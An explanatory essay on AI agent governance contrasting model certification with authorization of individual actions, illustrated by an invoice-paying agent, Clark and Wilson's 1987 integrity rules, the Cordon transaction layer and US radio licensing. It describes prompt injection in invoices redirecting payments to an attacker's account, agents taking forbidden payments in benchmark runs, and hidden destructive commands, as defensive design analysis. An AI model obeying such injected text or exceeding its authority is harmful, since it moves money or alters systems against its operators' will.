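# Authorizing individual actions versus certifying models in AI agent governance

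## Approving a model and authorizing an action

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions in other systems as well as produce text. A company might use one to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and instructs the bank to pay. This is now ordinary office automation. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate accounts-payable agents that capture invoices, validate them, flag likely duplicates and execute payments.

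Deciding that the invoice agent is fit for accounts-payable work is different from deciding that it may now pay this supplier 8,400 euros. How far the first kind of decision can replace the second is a practical question. Without any payment checks, the company relies on a judgement it made before the invoice existed, but checking every payment gives up much of the speed it bought the agent for.

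### How the agent moves money

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agents as compound software systems that contain at least one AI model and act within an environment. The model only produces text. To move money, it has to write a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to read, change or send something. The request names a function and fills in its parameters. In an example from *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a user tells an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill it describes, and the agent calls a money-sending function with the utility's account number, the amount of 156.90 euros and a subject line.

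*Agent-Sentry* treats that payment as legitimate because the file describes a bill and contains no instructions to the AI. If the invoice included small print telling any AI reader to send the money to a new account, that would be a prompt injection. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material an agent reads and meant to redirect what it does. The model receives both the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as text, and it may follow instructions in the invoice instead of the company's. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) classify prompt injection as a way around authorization, because it lets a stranger use authority that the company granted for its own purposes.

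One defence is a policy gate, software outside the model that checks each tool call before it takes effect and allows it, denies it or escalates it to a person. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives sample limits of 5,000 dollars per transaction and 25,000 dollars a day for an agent that may make payments. Text that deceives the model does not change those limits, because the gate does not use the model to make its decisions. A gate with only those two limits would still allow a 4,000-dollar transfer to a thief. Blocking that transfer requires another rule about who may receive money.

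### The two decisions defined

Model certification is a decision, made before use, that a model or system is fit for a stated use. It covers many future actions. Action authorization is a decision that one particular action, with its actual parameters, may go ahead now. The two compare as follows for the invoice agent.

| | Model certification | Action authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A regulator, an outside certifier, or a senior official of the company that uses the agent | Whoever has authority over that payment: a finance manager, or a policy gate that applies the company's rules |
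| When | Before use, and again after significant changes | After the agent proposes the payment and before the money moves |
| On what evidence | Tests, design documents, the record of earlier use | This invoice, its order and delivery record, the supplier's account, the spending limit in force today |
| For how many actions | All those within the stated use | One |
| What ends it | An end date, withdrawal, or a change to the model, its tools or its setting | Execution, expiry, or a change in the payment or in the facts behind it |

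Authorizing a payment can require evidence that no earlier test of the model could supply. In a sample procedure in *TRACE* (2026), an agent handling a 45,000-dollar invoice from a consulting firm has to confirm that the vendor is on the approved list, that the order, receipt and invoice match, that an active contract covers the work, and that enough money remains in the budget.

Zhao and Lin (2026) built the benchmark in *DEPUTYBENCH* around this dependence on current facts. In one task, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's records lowers it to 50,000. In one version the notice is already in force, so the agent should refuse; in the other it takes effect later, so the agent should approve. Across all the paired tasks, 12 models avoided the forbidden action in 88.0% of the runs that called for restraint, and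 handled both versions correctly in 79.1% of pairs. The simulated company lacked the check that would have blocked a forbidden action, so the scores measure the models' own judgement.

Such scores are useful evidence for certification. A buyer would learn from them that OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra avoided harm in 99.1% of the risky runs but left 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished, and that ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Turbo avoided harm in only 62.7% of the risky runs. The scores don't show whether the notice is in force this morning. For Surapani and colleagues, the model proposes a call and something else has to decide on it, so even a good model looking up the notice for itself does not count as authorization. A follow-up experiment by Zhao and Lin partly supports their caution. When the record needed to decide was missing, six models took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5%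 when the record plainly withheld permission. Most of that gap came from four privacy tasks, though, and outside them it was too small to distinguish from chance.

The two approvals also lapse for different reasons. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that become invalid when an agent's technical specifications or environment change; adding a tool that can alter a database may be enough. Surapani and colleagues would likewise require a new approval if an agent approved to read a calendar later gained access to payments. Approval of a single payment can lapse even when the agent has not changed. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that evidence may expire, a new policy may replace the old one, or the action may change so that the approval covers only an earlier version. If a gate clears a payment on Monday and the bank executes it on Friday, the facts may have changed in between.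 *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that an early check at the gateway cannot by itself make delayed execution safe.

Some approvals fit neither definition neatly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a payroll agent at the Hong Kong firm Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. The director does not judge whether the agent is fit for payroll work in general or see the final sum. The cap becomes part of an action authorization when software checks the actual transfer against it and lets the transfer through.

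### "Authorization" in US federal usage

The US government uses the word *authorization* for both decisions. Its definitions in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary include a senior official's decision to let a system operate and the process of verifying that a specific entity has approval for a requested action. Only the second is action authorization as defined above.

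NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) defines an "authorization to operate" as the official management decision to run an information system and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation. The official bases this decision on a package of documents that includes the security and privacy plans, assessments of the controls, and any plans for fixing weaknesses. A "type authorization" uses one package for identical copies of a system in specified environments, according to NIST's glossary entry *type authorization*. The framework's example is a standard financial system that an organisation deploys in several locations. An official at each site still has to accept the risk of running it there.

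Both are model certification, despite their names. An agency could grant its invoice system an authorization to operate without anyone approving any individual invoice. The grounds for ending the approval also fit the definition. NIST provides for termination dates, rescission when a system's owner violates the terms, and a new review after significant changes such as a new application or type of information. Under "ongoing authorization", continuous monitoring replaces the fixed end date, but the official still weighs the risk of the whole system.

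### Law, risk and responsibility

The question of whether certification can replace action authorization may be about law, risk or responsibility, and the answer can differ for each. If a company's clerk approves every payment without reading it, the company may satisfy the law and have a record of who approved each transfer without reducing its risk.

The legal issue is which approvals the rules require and whether approving a model can satisfy a requirement to authorize an action, or the reverse. A certificate can determine what a company may deploy without determining who must approve a transfer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about the EU's register of AI systems, which records that a system exists and who provides it but does not bind the system's conduct at run time to that record. Private standards can have the same gap. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents,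 requires that unauthorized agent actions be prevented, but *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that it does not specify the run-time mechanism. Certification under AIUC-1 therefore presupposes some control over individual actions.

Assessing risk means comparing expected losses under certification alone with the losses and costs that remain once each action is also checked. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models certification as a ceiling on expected risk. Suppose the invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a month and gets one in a thousand wrong. Ten errors of 50 euros cost less than having a clerk inspect all 10,000 payments, but ten errors of 80,000 euros probably cost more. This calculation assumes that errors in use resemble errors in testing. Fraud violates that assumption because someone who finds a prompt injection that works will repeat it for the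 largest sum that gets through.

Responsibility concerns who must answer for the payment afterwards. The official who signs an authorization to operate accepts a system's risk in advance, and a company could decide that whoever certified its invoice agent answers for every payment. Surapani and colleagues go further and want each consequential action to be traceable to a human being, to stay within what that person delegated, and to remain open to challenge. An approved system can also gain authority that no one intended to give it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* describes agents in financial services that began as cautious decision aids. Their firms gradually relaxed the confirmation requirements and raised the thresholds, until a system with far greater authority was running under the governance of the old pilot. According to a summary quoted in the paper,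 no one had actually made the decision to do this.

### Three answers

On one view, certification can be enough when the task is narrow and the tests resemble the work. Medicine has precedents. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* cites the US clearance of LumineticsCore, which diagnoses an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the EU approval of ChestLink, which reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Feng and colleagues describe agents with this degree of autonomy, whose users can only watch them and switch them off in an emergency. They accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but note that people can make results worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. They propose that an outside body issue certificates setting the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model,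 tools and setting. The medical precedents apply only partly to payments, because an invoice, unlike an X-ray, has an author who stands to gain from a wrong reading.

Others hold that every consequential action needs its own decision. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) starts from the way institutions treat doctors. To prescribe a controlled drug, a doctor needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration in addition to general competence, and a separate authority vouches for each of the three. Nobody inspects the doctor's reasoning. Under the same regime, an agent would plan freely but could not execute a high-risk action until independent sources had signed evidence for that action alone, with an expiry time. Salfeld-Nebgen argues that this is needed because the agent may not have the relevant facts. A payment can use the right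 tool and a plausible sum and still be wrong because of something recorded in a system the agent never consulted. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which belongs to the model, from authority, which belongs to the deployment, and argues that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that collecting signed evidence takes time and may be out of proportion for routine work, that a source can sign something false, and that an agent can reach a harmful end through steps that each pass. The scheme also covers only the actions that somebody has designated as high-risk.

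A third position divides the work between approving uses in advance and authorizing individual actions. IMDA advises organisations to judge first whether a use is suitable for an agent, and then to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before payments and other irreversible actions. It regards continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale. *Delegation Rights* similarly proposes certification task by task, so that permission to compare products does not become permission to pay for them. IMDA reports that Dayos, a Singapore company, scored its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and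 the agent does not touch the remaining 10%. This approach depends on sorting actions correctly, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may find it hard to tell which of its actions are consequential. A thief who knows the threshold for approval can also send many payments just below it. Businesses faced the same problem with human clerks, and in 1987 Clark and Wilson turned their practice into rules for computers. Under these rules, data may change only through fixed procedures that keep them valid (well-formed transactions), and no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive operation (separation of duties).

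## Clark and Wilson's integrity rules of 1987

David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published their rules in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). That October, 38 researchers, system designers, consultants and corporate security managers spent three days at Bentley College in Massachusetts testing them. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper with the participants' criticisms and a reply from Clark and Wilson.

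### The complaint about military rules

In 1987 the best-known standard for secure computers was the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", which dealt mainly with secrecy. Under its strictest controls, every file has a classification and every user has a clearance, and the computer compares the two before anyone reads or writes. A user with Secret clearance cannot open a Top Secret file, and a program that has read a Top Secret file cannot copy its contents into a Secret one.

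A clerk who keeps a company's supplier accounts needs to read and change them all day. The clerk might enter a wrong sum by mistake or pay a friend on purpose, and a rule about who may write to the file prevents neither. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care most about preventing fraud and error, and that the military mechanisms were not enough for this. Their scheme lets the clerk run a particular program on the supplier accounts but gives no general permission to write to them. They later played down the contrast between commercial and military security in their title, since armed forces also need correct records and companies also keep secrets.

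### Double entry and divided duties

The idea of a well-formed transaction comes from bookkeeping. In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records every change in two places that have to match. When an invoice for 8,400 euros arrives, the company adds that amount to both what it owes the supplier and the cost of what it bought. When it pays, it subtracts the amount from both the debt and its cash. If someone sends the money without a matching entry, the totals disagree, and the company finds the mismatch when it next balances its books. According to *Security Policies*, a survey from the University of Cambridge, this kind of bookkeeping dates from the Middle Ages, and banks balance their books every day. Clark and Wilson noted that bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected mistakes with new entries, so the books served as a log and any erasure suggested fraud.

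The records in balanced books agree with one another (internal consistency) but may not match the world (external consistency). A computer cannot directly check whether the 40 chairs in its stock records are in the storeroom. Clark and Wilson addressed this problem with separation of duties. In their example, one employee authorizes a purchase order, a second records that the goods have arrived, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorizes payment once the earlier steps are complete. An employee who controlled all four steps could order from a nonexistent company, record a delivery and pay the invoice, and the books would still balance. With a different person at each step, the same fraud would require a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson suggested assigning people at random to make conspiracy harder.

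The workshop group on the match between systems and reality, for which Wilson was the reporter, considered having two people type in the same data a weak form of division of duty. It preferred having two people reach the same result by independent routes. According to the summary in Katzke and Ruthberg, the strongest arrangement divides the work among people whose interests and abilities differ most.

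### The nine rules

Clark and Wilson named two kinds of data and two kinds of program. Constrained data items are the data the rules protect, such as the ledger, the supplier list and the stock records. Unconstrained data items are all other data, including user input. A transformation procedure is a program that is allowed to change constrained data, and it implements a well-formed transaction. An integrity verification procedure checks whether the constrained data are valid when it runs, as balancing the books does.

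Rules C1 to C5 concern certification by people, and rules E1 to E4 concern enforcement by the computer. Clark and Wilson used "certification" to mean any accepted way of establishing that a procedure works correctly, from formal proof to inspection.

C1 requires the verification procedures, whenever they run, to establish that all constrained data are valid. C2 requires people to certify that every transformation procedure, given valid data, leaves the data valid. The certificate lists the data the procedure may work on, because a program that is safe on the supplier ledger may be unsafe on the payroll. E1 requires the computer to keep this list and to let only certified procedures change constrained data, and only the data listed for them.

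E2 requires the computer to keep a list of triples, each made up of a user, a procedure and a set of data items, and to refuse any execution that matches no triple. C3 requires people to certify that these triples respect the separation of duties, so that no clerk has entries for all four purchasing steps. E3 requires the computer to authenticate each user who tries to run a procedure, because the triples would give no protection if anyone could pose as the finance manager.

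Under C4, every transformation procedure must log enough information for someone to reconstruct the operation later. Procedures can add to the log but cannot change existing entries.

C5 deals with data from outside. It requires any procedure that accepts an unconstrained item to perform a valid transformation or none at all, for every possible value of that item. Clark and Wilson were thinking of programs that check what an operator types and reject bad entries.

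Rule E4 allows only the people who certify a procedure to change the lists attached to it, and forbids them to run the procedure. Otherwise a programmer could certify a fraudulent payment program and then use it. The workshop's auditing group thought there were more rules than necessary, because E2 already covered E1, and C3 and E4 were ways of carrying out E2.

### The induction argument

Clark and Wilson's argument for the rules resembles a proof by induction that the constrained data remain valid from one state to the next.

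- A verification procedure establishes V(s₀) for a starting state s₀.
- Certification under C2 establishes, for every transformation procedure T, that if V(s) then V(T(s)).
- Enforcement under E1 ensures that every later state results from running some certified T on the state before it.

V therefore holds after any number of transactions, so the company does not have to inspect its books after every payment to know that they are still valid.

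The argument fails if anything other than a certified procedure can change the data. A technician who edits the database file directly produces a state that no certified procedure would have produced. Workshop participants called this "superzapping" and concluded that the rules depend on a trustworthy operating system.

The procedures must also run one at a time, or produce the same result as if they had. Suppose 10,000 euros remain in a budget and two payments of 8,400 euros start together. Each procedure reads the same balance, confirms that it covers the payment and pays, so the company overspends by 6,800 euros, although either payment alone would have been valid. Database systems commonly prevent this by ensuring that simultaneous transactions have the same result as if they had run in sequence.

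The workshop's assurance group seriously doubted that anyone could carry out the induction for a real system. It suspected Clark and Wilson of using "valid" in two senses. Someone who certifies a single procedure looks at the few items it touches, while the conclusion concerns all the data together. A payment procedure that refuses anything above 5,000 euros can look correct on its own, yet twenty payments of 4,000 euros overspend a budget of 50,000. The logic is sound if V includes the budget and the certifiers test each procedure against the whole of V. But it is hard to write a V that is both complete enough to matter and simple enough to test. "The books balance" is easy to test, but as the group pointed out, users could then corrupt the accounts in any way that kept them balanced. The group asked for a worked example, ideally with a computer-checked proof.

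In their reply, Clark and Wilson gave the verification procedure a more practical purpose. The induction hardly needs it, because the company could start with an empty database, which is valid by definition. They accepted a critic's remark that the procedure is necessary only because nobody fully trusts the rest of the method. Companies likewise balance their books at the end of the year even if their controls have worked well. The auditing group considered data more doubtful the longer they went without verification, and suggested stamping them with the date of the last check. The assurance group was less hopeful about such checks, because programmers would probably write the verification and payment procedures from the same specification, and both would lack whatever it left out.

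### Certification and enforcement

The rules already combine approval in advance with checks at the time of use. People certify a payment procedure before anyone uses it, and that decision covers every run until the program changes. At each run, the computer checks whether this user may apply this procedure to these data. The induction depends on both, because certified procedures protect nothing if users can bypass them, and a check at each run achieves little if the listed procedure is faulty.

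However, the computer's check is narrower than action authorization, because it only confirms that a triple is on the list. Whether the company should pay this supplier 8,400 euros today also depends on the tests inside the certified procedure and on the manager who carries out the final purchasing step. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) describes a model that attaches permissions to job roles and includes Clark and Wilson's triples as a special case. In that model too, a transaction may be on a role's list and still not be executable. The assurance group noticed a common rule that a fixed list handles badly. Many firms require one signature on a cheque below 1,000 dollars and two above it, so the number of people who must sign depends on the amount.

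Clark and Wilson wanted to move as much work as possible from certification to enforcement, because certification is complicated and prone to error, and people have to repeat it whenever a program changes. The enforcement rules are the same for every application, so a manufacturer can build them into a computer once. The assurance group called enforcing these rules a solved problem, since several existing or planned machines could do it. Its doubts were about the certification (C) rules. Wilson's group wanted research on how far computers could take over C1 and C3. Another group discussed giving the computer an explicit list of conflicting duties to enforce, because a company with hundreds of data items and frequent changes of access could not keep certifying by hand that no conflicts existed.

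Clark and Wilson noted that a computer can check that different users carry out different steps, but a person usually has to decide whether those users have conflicting motives. Enforcement also depends on people filling in long and complicated lists, so Clark and Wilson wanted a badly completed list to block an action by default.

### The invoice agent under the nine rules

The 1987 rules were meant for clerks and conventional programs, so applying them to an invoice agent is an inference. How they apply depends largely on which role the model is given. If a company treats the whole agent as a transformation procedure, C2 requires it to certify that the agent preserves validity every time, but testing a model shows only how often it does. With the earlier figures of 10,000 payments a month and one error in a thousand, the chance of a month without an error is about 1 in 22,000, if errors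 are independent. The first error would probably occur within a week and break the induction.

The model fits better under C5. The company can treat the model's proposed payment as unconstrained data, like something a stranger typed. An ordinary program receives the tool call and must either make a valid payment or do nothing, whatever the call contains. The program takes the supplier's bank account from the company's own list and ignores any account number in the call. It looks up the order and delivery record itself, checks that nobody has already paid the invoice, and applies the spending limit. The program is small enough for people to review. Even a prompt injection that completely controls the model changes only the program's input.

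The other rules can be applied in the same way:

| Rule | Possible application to the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| C1 | A program outside the agent balances the ledger, and staff compare it with bank statements and stock counts |
| C2 | Reviewers certify the payment program, including its effect on budgets and supplier balances |
| C3 | Reviewers confirm that no employee or agent can add a supplier, record a delivery and release the payment |
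| C4 | The payment program records the invoice, the model's proposal and the result in a log that the agent cannot alter |
| C5 | The payment program makes a valid payment or none, whatever the model writes |
| E1 | The ledger and the bank connection accept changes only from certified programs |
| E2 | The agent may submit payments for listed accounts but may not run the program that adds suppliers |
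| E3 | The agent logs in under its own identity and cannot borrow a manager's |
| E4 | Only the certifying staff can change these permissions, and they cannot make payments themselves |

Several recent systems have a similar structure. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), a model's output is an uncommitted proposal, and deterministic software decides whether to admit and commit it. The guarantees hold regardless of who or what makes the proposal, which is close to C5's "any possible value", but they depend on constraints that the system takes as trusted. *ClinGuard* (2026) limits a language model in clinical coordination to extracting information, drafting and suggesting candidates, and leaves compliance, authorization and execution to deterministic components. It calls this separation of duties. Clark and Wilson's version separated people who might otherwise commit fraud together, so a split between a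 model and a program keeps only part of the original idea.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the distinction to individual fields of a tool call. An agent may read outside text as evidence, but raw outside text cannot set protected fields such as the choice of tool or the approval status. The attacks it considers include outside text that changes the recipient. The invoice agent could use the supplier's email as evidence that the company owes money, but not to set the account that receives the payment. The scheme assumes that the approval records are correct and the tools trustworthy, so it would not detect a false approval that an employee entered.

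If a payment needs a manager's approval, the bank must also execute exactly the payment that the manager approved. *Provable Authority* (2026) treats well-formed transactions and separation of duties as classical requirements. Its scheme computes a digest, a short code derived from every material field of the transaction, and carries it from the approval through the policy decision to the credential used for execution. If someone changes the payee after approval, the digest no longer matches. Rule E2 alone would miss the change, because the user, the program and the data items would all be the same.

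### False records and missing payments

Suppose the supplier list includes a fake consultancy, and employees' records include a purchase order for its work and a confirmation that the work is complete. The agent receives the consultancy's invoice and proposes to pay it. The payment program finds that the records agree, sends the money and leaves the books in balance. If one employee could create all those records, the company has broken rule C3. If several employees conspired, the company may have followed all nine rules and still paid for work that was never done.

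An invoice agent that raises orders, confirms deliveries and releases payments can make this fraud easier. It has all the powers that Clark and Wilson wanted to keep apart, and an attacker could use them together through one successful prompt injection. Giving each step to a different agent may help, though whether one AI can check another is a separate question. Clark and Wilson stated their separation rules in terms of people because people, rather than processes, commit fraud. But they noted that a computer has trouble telling whether two user accounts belong to the same person.

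Detecting an invented supplier takes evidence from outside the records. Wilson's group wanted C1 to require external checks explicitly, such as counting the items in a storeroom's bins. Bank auditors similarly write to customers to confirm their balances. An invoice agent could draft the letters and compare the replies, but somebody has to count the items in the bins. Consulting work leaves nothing to count, so the company would have to ask whoever was meant to receive the advice. Clark and Wilson conceded that their model works best where there is an external reality to compare with the data. Nobody can check a forecast this way until the forecast period is over.

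flashdba's *Transactions Assume Intent. Agents Don't Guarantee It*, an essay by a database practitioner, describes a different failure in a hypothetical example. An agent that manages supplier payments classifies an invoice as a duplicate and suppresses the payment. The supplier had resubmitted the invoice for a partly fulfilled order, but the agent lacked that history. The database stays consistent and the log shows a permitted action. The example exposes a gap in C5, which a program can satisfy by doing nothing. The company would find the wrongly withheld payment only if a verification procedure looked for unpaid debts or the supplier complained.

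flashdba goes further and argues that for fifty years a technically correct database entry was also, in practice, one that somebody had intended and authorized, because a human being always stood behind it. The fictitious supplier in the 1987 paper makes this hard to accept. Its entries were technically correct, and the employee who made them had no authority to pay an invented company. Agents can widen the gap between a valid record and a justified decision, especially if they make hundreds of entries before anyone looks, but companies were already dividing duties among clerks because of that gap.

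### Commands and messages without fixed procedures

The nine rules assume that a company can list its transformation procedures. An accounts department may need only a few dozen. A coding agent writes shell commands, lines of text that can delete, copy or send almost anything its user account can reach. A general "run this command" procedure cannot pass C5, because some of its possible inputs are destructive. The company could certify a short list of commands instead, but then the agent could no longer do much of the work people want from it.

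Messages are difficult for another reason. An email to a supplier may accept a higher price or admit a debt without changing any ledger. A program can check the address and perhaps search for confidential data, but it has no equivalent of a balanced ledger for testing what the email means.

*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, judged Clark and Wilson's model "overengineered for chat-mediated AI", partly because the model expects each application to define its own verification procedures. It chose Bell-LaPadula instead, the military secrecy model behind the rules that Clark and Wilson had found insufficient for business. Its reasons included easier formal verification and the view that integrity matters only after confidentiality is secure. That priority may suit an assistant with access to someone's private messages, but it is less suitable for an agent that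 pays invoices. *enclawed* did keep one idea from 1987, the well-formed transaction, which it applies to the assistant's actions through a buffer that allows a rollback.

### Cordon's transactions for agents

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, deal with shell commands by examining their effects before those effects become permanent. Cordon is software that sits between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction. It works as follows:

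1. Cordon intercepts each tool call and attaches it to the current task.
2. It applies file changes to a "shadow" version of the workspace. The agent can see its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.
3. It holds messages and other external actions in an outbox.
4. It records which results influenced later results, changes and messages. If the agent summarizes a secret file, the summary remains linked to the secret.
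5. At the end it checks all the changes and pending actions together, then commits them, discards them or asks for approval.

Chen and colleagues express the condition for committing a transaction T as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at that time. E is the set of external actions, which must still be waiting in the outbox. W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo.

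For a shell command, Cordon copies the working directory, runs the command there with network access blocked by default, and lists the files that changed. In one test, an agent ran a helper command that looked routine but added data to a configuration file for remote logins. The change wasn't visible in the tool call, but it showed up in the copy, and Cordon blocked it. In another test, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed.

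Chen and colleagues cite Clark and Wilson's emphasis on well-formed transactions and say that Cordon inherits the principle of controlling every route to the data. Cordon also moves work from certification to enforcement, as Clark and Wilson had hoped. Nobody has to certify the helper command in advance, because Cordon examines what the command did. People still have to decide which files are sensitive and how many deletions to allow, so some of the certification has moved from the commands to the policy.

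Checking a whole task can reveal harm that no single step shows. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that investigates a computer failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, and the message may no longer contain the key in a form that a filter would detect, but Cordon's record still connects the message to the secret. Cordon could also catch the twenty payments that together overspend a budget, but only if it had a budget rule and the payments belonged to the same task.

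The evaluation used 45 workflows, each built to end in a harmful effect. An unprotected agent produced the effect in all 45, while Cordon intercepted every one before it became permanent. Stand-ins for nine kinds of existing defence, each tested on five workflows, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules describe, so the result is good evidence that the mechanism works on those harms but weaker evidence about attacks that someone else might invent.

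An interception can also end in a request for approval. When the experimenters approved every request, Cordon issued 45 approval requests across the 45 workflows, and the average task took 31.4 seconds, up from 25.6 without Cordon. When they rejected the requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the unsafe work stopped early. On ordinary tasks, the agent's success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one standard benchmark, and 100% either way on another. Cordon therefore did not prevent ordinary work from finishing, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often it interrupted that work with approval requests.

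Rollback worked well for local files. Cordon discarded an agent's failed changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its task in all 15 trials. Resetting the files with Git, a common tool for tracking code versions, left a median of 73 unwanted differences, and the agent could not resume in any trial. When Git's cleanup command was also used, the agent could resume in 12 of 15 trials.

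*Agentic Transaction* (2026) lets an agent's work commit only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves every "semantic invariant", which corresponds to V in the induction. Otherwise, the system undoes the changes or compensates for them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the requirement that procedures run as though in sequence, which is harder to meet when several agents use the same resources. Its system delays a commit until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. It holds back actions that can wait and blocks irreversible ones until the commit. It lets reversible external actions happen early and tries to compensate for them if the transaction fails. This protection depends on classifying actions correctly, because a bank transfer labeled as reversible may be sent too soon.

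Cordon's guarantees cover only tools whose effects it can observe and control. It either blocks an unsupported tool or records that the tool has crossed its boundary. It cannot recall a message or payment after release. Cordon could hold the invoice agent's payment in the outbox and trace the bank account to its source. If the account came from an email, a policy could stop the transfer. If it came from the company's own supplier list, where conspiring employees had entered a fictitious consultancy, the trace would give no reason to block the payment.

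## Type approval and licensing of radio equipment

Clark and Wilson's rules combined certified procedures with a check at each run. Radio regulators in the United States have used similar controls, separately and together, for more than a century. They first approved stations and their operators, then shifted much of the work to approving equipment designs. In one shared band, they now also require permission for each period of transmission.

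### Stations and operators

The US Radio Act of 1912 required a federal licence for each transmitting station and another for its operator. The station licence stated the owner, location and purpose, and set the wavelengths and hours of use. Like a model certification, it covered many later messages with one decision, but it applied to a single installation, so an identical transmitter elsewhere needed its own licence.

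Courts later held that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant or punish a station for leaving its assigned frequency. Broadcasters changed frequency as they liked and interfered with one another's signals. Congress passed a stronger law in 1927, and the Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which can refuse a licence if granting it would not serve the public interest. Judging stations one by one made sense because a single powerful transmitter could spoil reception across a region.

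### Low-power devices and equipment approval

In the 1930s people could buy record players that sent music by radio to a receiver in the same house. Licensing every owner would have taken a lot of work and prevented very little interference. In 1938 the FCC allowed such devices without a licence if their signal stayed below a set strength at a set distance. The rules for unlicensed devices are now in Part 15 of the FCC's regulations, which covers Wi-Fi routers, wireless headphones and garage-door openers. Users must accept interference from others and must not cause harmful interference. If the FCC tells them a device is causing harmful interference, they must switch it off.

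With no licence application to review, the regulator depended more on the manufacturer. In 1968 Congress gave the FCC power over the manufacture, import and sale of equipment that can cause interference. The main procedure for transmitters, called certification, is a kind of type approval, which means official approval of a product design based on tests. The approval covers every unit made to that design. A laboratory measures a sample's power, frequencies and stray emissions, and an FCC-recognized certification body reviews the results. Each unit carries an identifier called an FCC ID. The manufacturer needs further approval to raise the power or add frequencies later.

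### The end of Citizens Band licences

Citizens Band (CB) is a short-range voice radio service for the general public. Users once needed individual licences, but in the 1970s CB became a craze, partly because truck drivers used it to find fuel and warn one another about speed traps. Applications reached hundreds of thousands a month, and many people transmitted without applying. The licence did little to control interference because it did not give users exclusive channels.

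In 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to license CB users by rule, which means that the regulation itself authorizes everyone who complies with it. The FCC stopped issuing individual CB licences the following year, but it still requires CB radios to be certified. The rules also limit ordinary AM voice transmissions to 4 watts.

### Why equipment approval could replace a licence

Low power restricts how far the harm can spread. In open space, a receiver ten times as far from a transmitter gets one-hundredth of the power. The harm is also mostly reversible, because interference ends when the transmitter stops. The radio's construction also enforces many of the limits. The owner of an unmodified CB set cannot tune it to a police frequency by mistake, and does not need to understand the regulations to stay within the power limit.

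These protections have gaps. CB signals sometimes reflect off the upper atmosphere and travel hundreds of miles. Some users attach illegal amplifiers that raise a radio's power above the limit the laboratory tested. Type approval also assumes that products behave in use as they did in the test, and Volkswagen later exploited that assumption with its diesel cars. In summer 2026, the FCC was still taking measures to strengthen the security and integrity of equipment authorization (Heitmann, Mercer and Brown, 2026, *FCC Download*).

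These failures were tolerable on CB because its users had no right to a clear channel. Certifying radios was not enough in a band with important existing users.

### Sharing a band with naval radar

In 2015 the FCC adopted rules for commercial use of frequencies between 3550 and 3700 MHz while naval radars continued to operate there. Businesses use the resulting Citizens Broadband Radio Service for private mobile networks, and internet providers use it to connect homes.

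eCFR's *Part 96—Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), in the version current on 16 June 2026, requires every transmitter to be of a certified type. A base station must also register with a spectrum access system and get the system's authorization before its first transmission. A spectrum access system is software, run by an FCC-approved company, that automatically assigns frequencies and power levels.

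Federal users have the highest priority, and the rules also protect certain satellite ground stations. Holders of priority licences come next, and each licence covers a 10 MHz channel in one county for ten years. Everyone else has general access, which requires no individual licence and gives no protection from interference by other general users. General users may also use priority channels wherever the licence holders are not using them.

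Bidders offered 4.6 billion dollars in the auction for priority licences, according to the Wireless Innovation Forum's *Inside the CBRS Ecosystem* (2025). A priority licence does not by itself allow its holder to transmit. The holder's base stations must be certified and registered like any other, and the access system can move them to another channel. The service therefore requires these users to have permission to transmit in addition to all the older forms of approval.

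### From registration to shutdown

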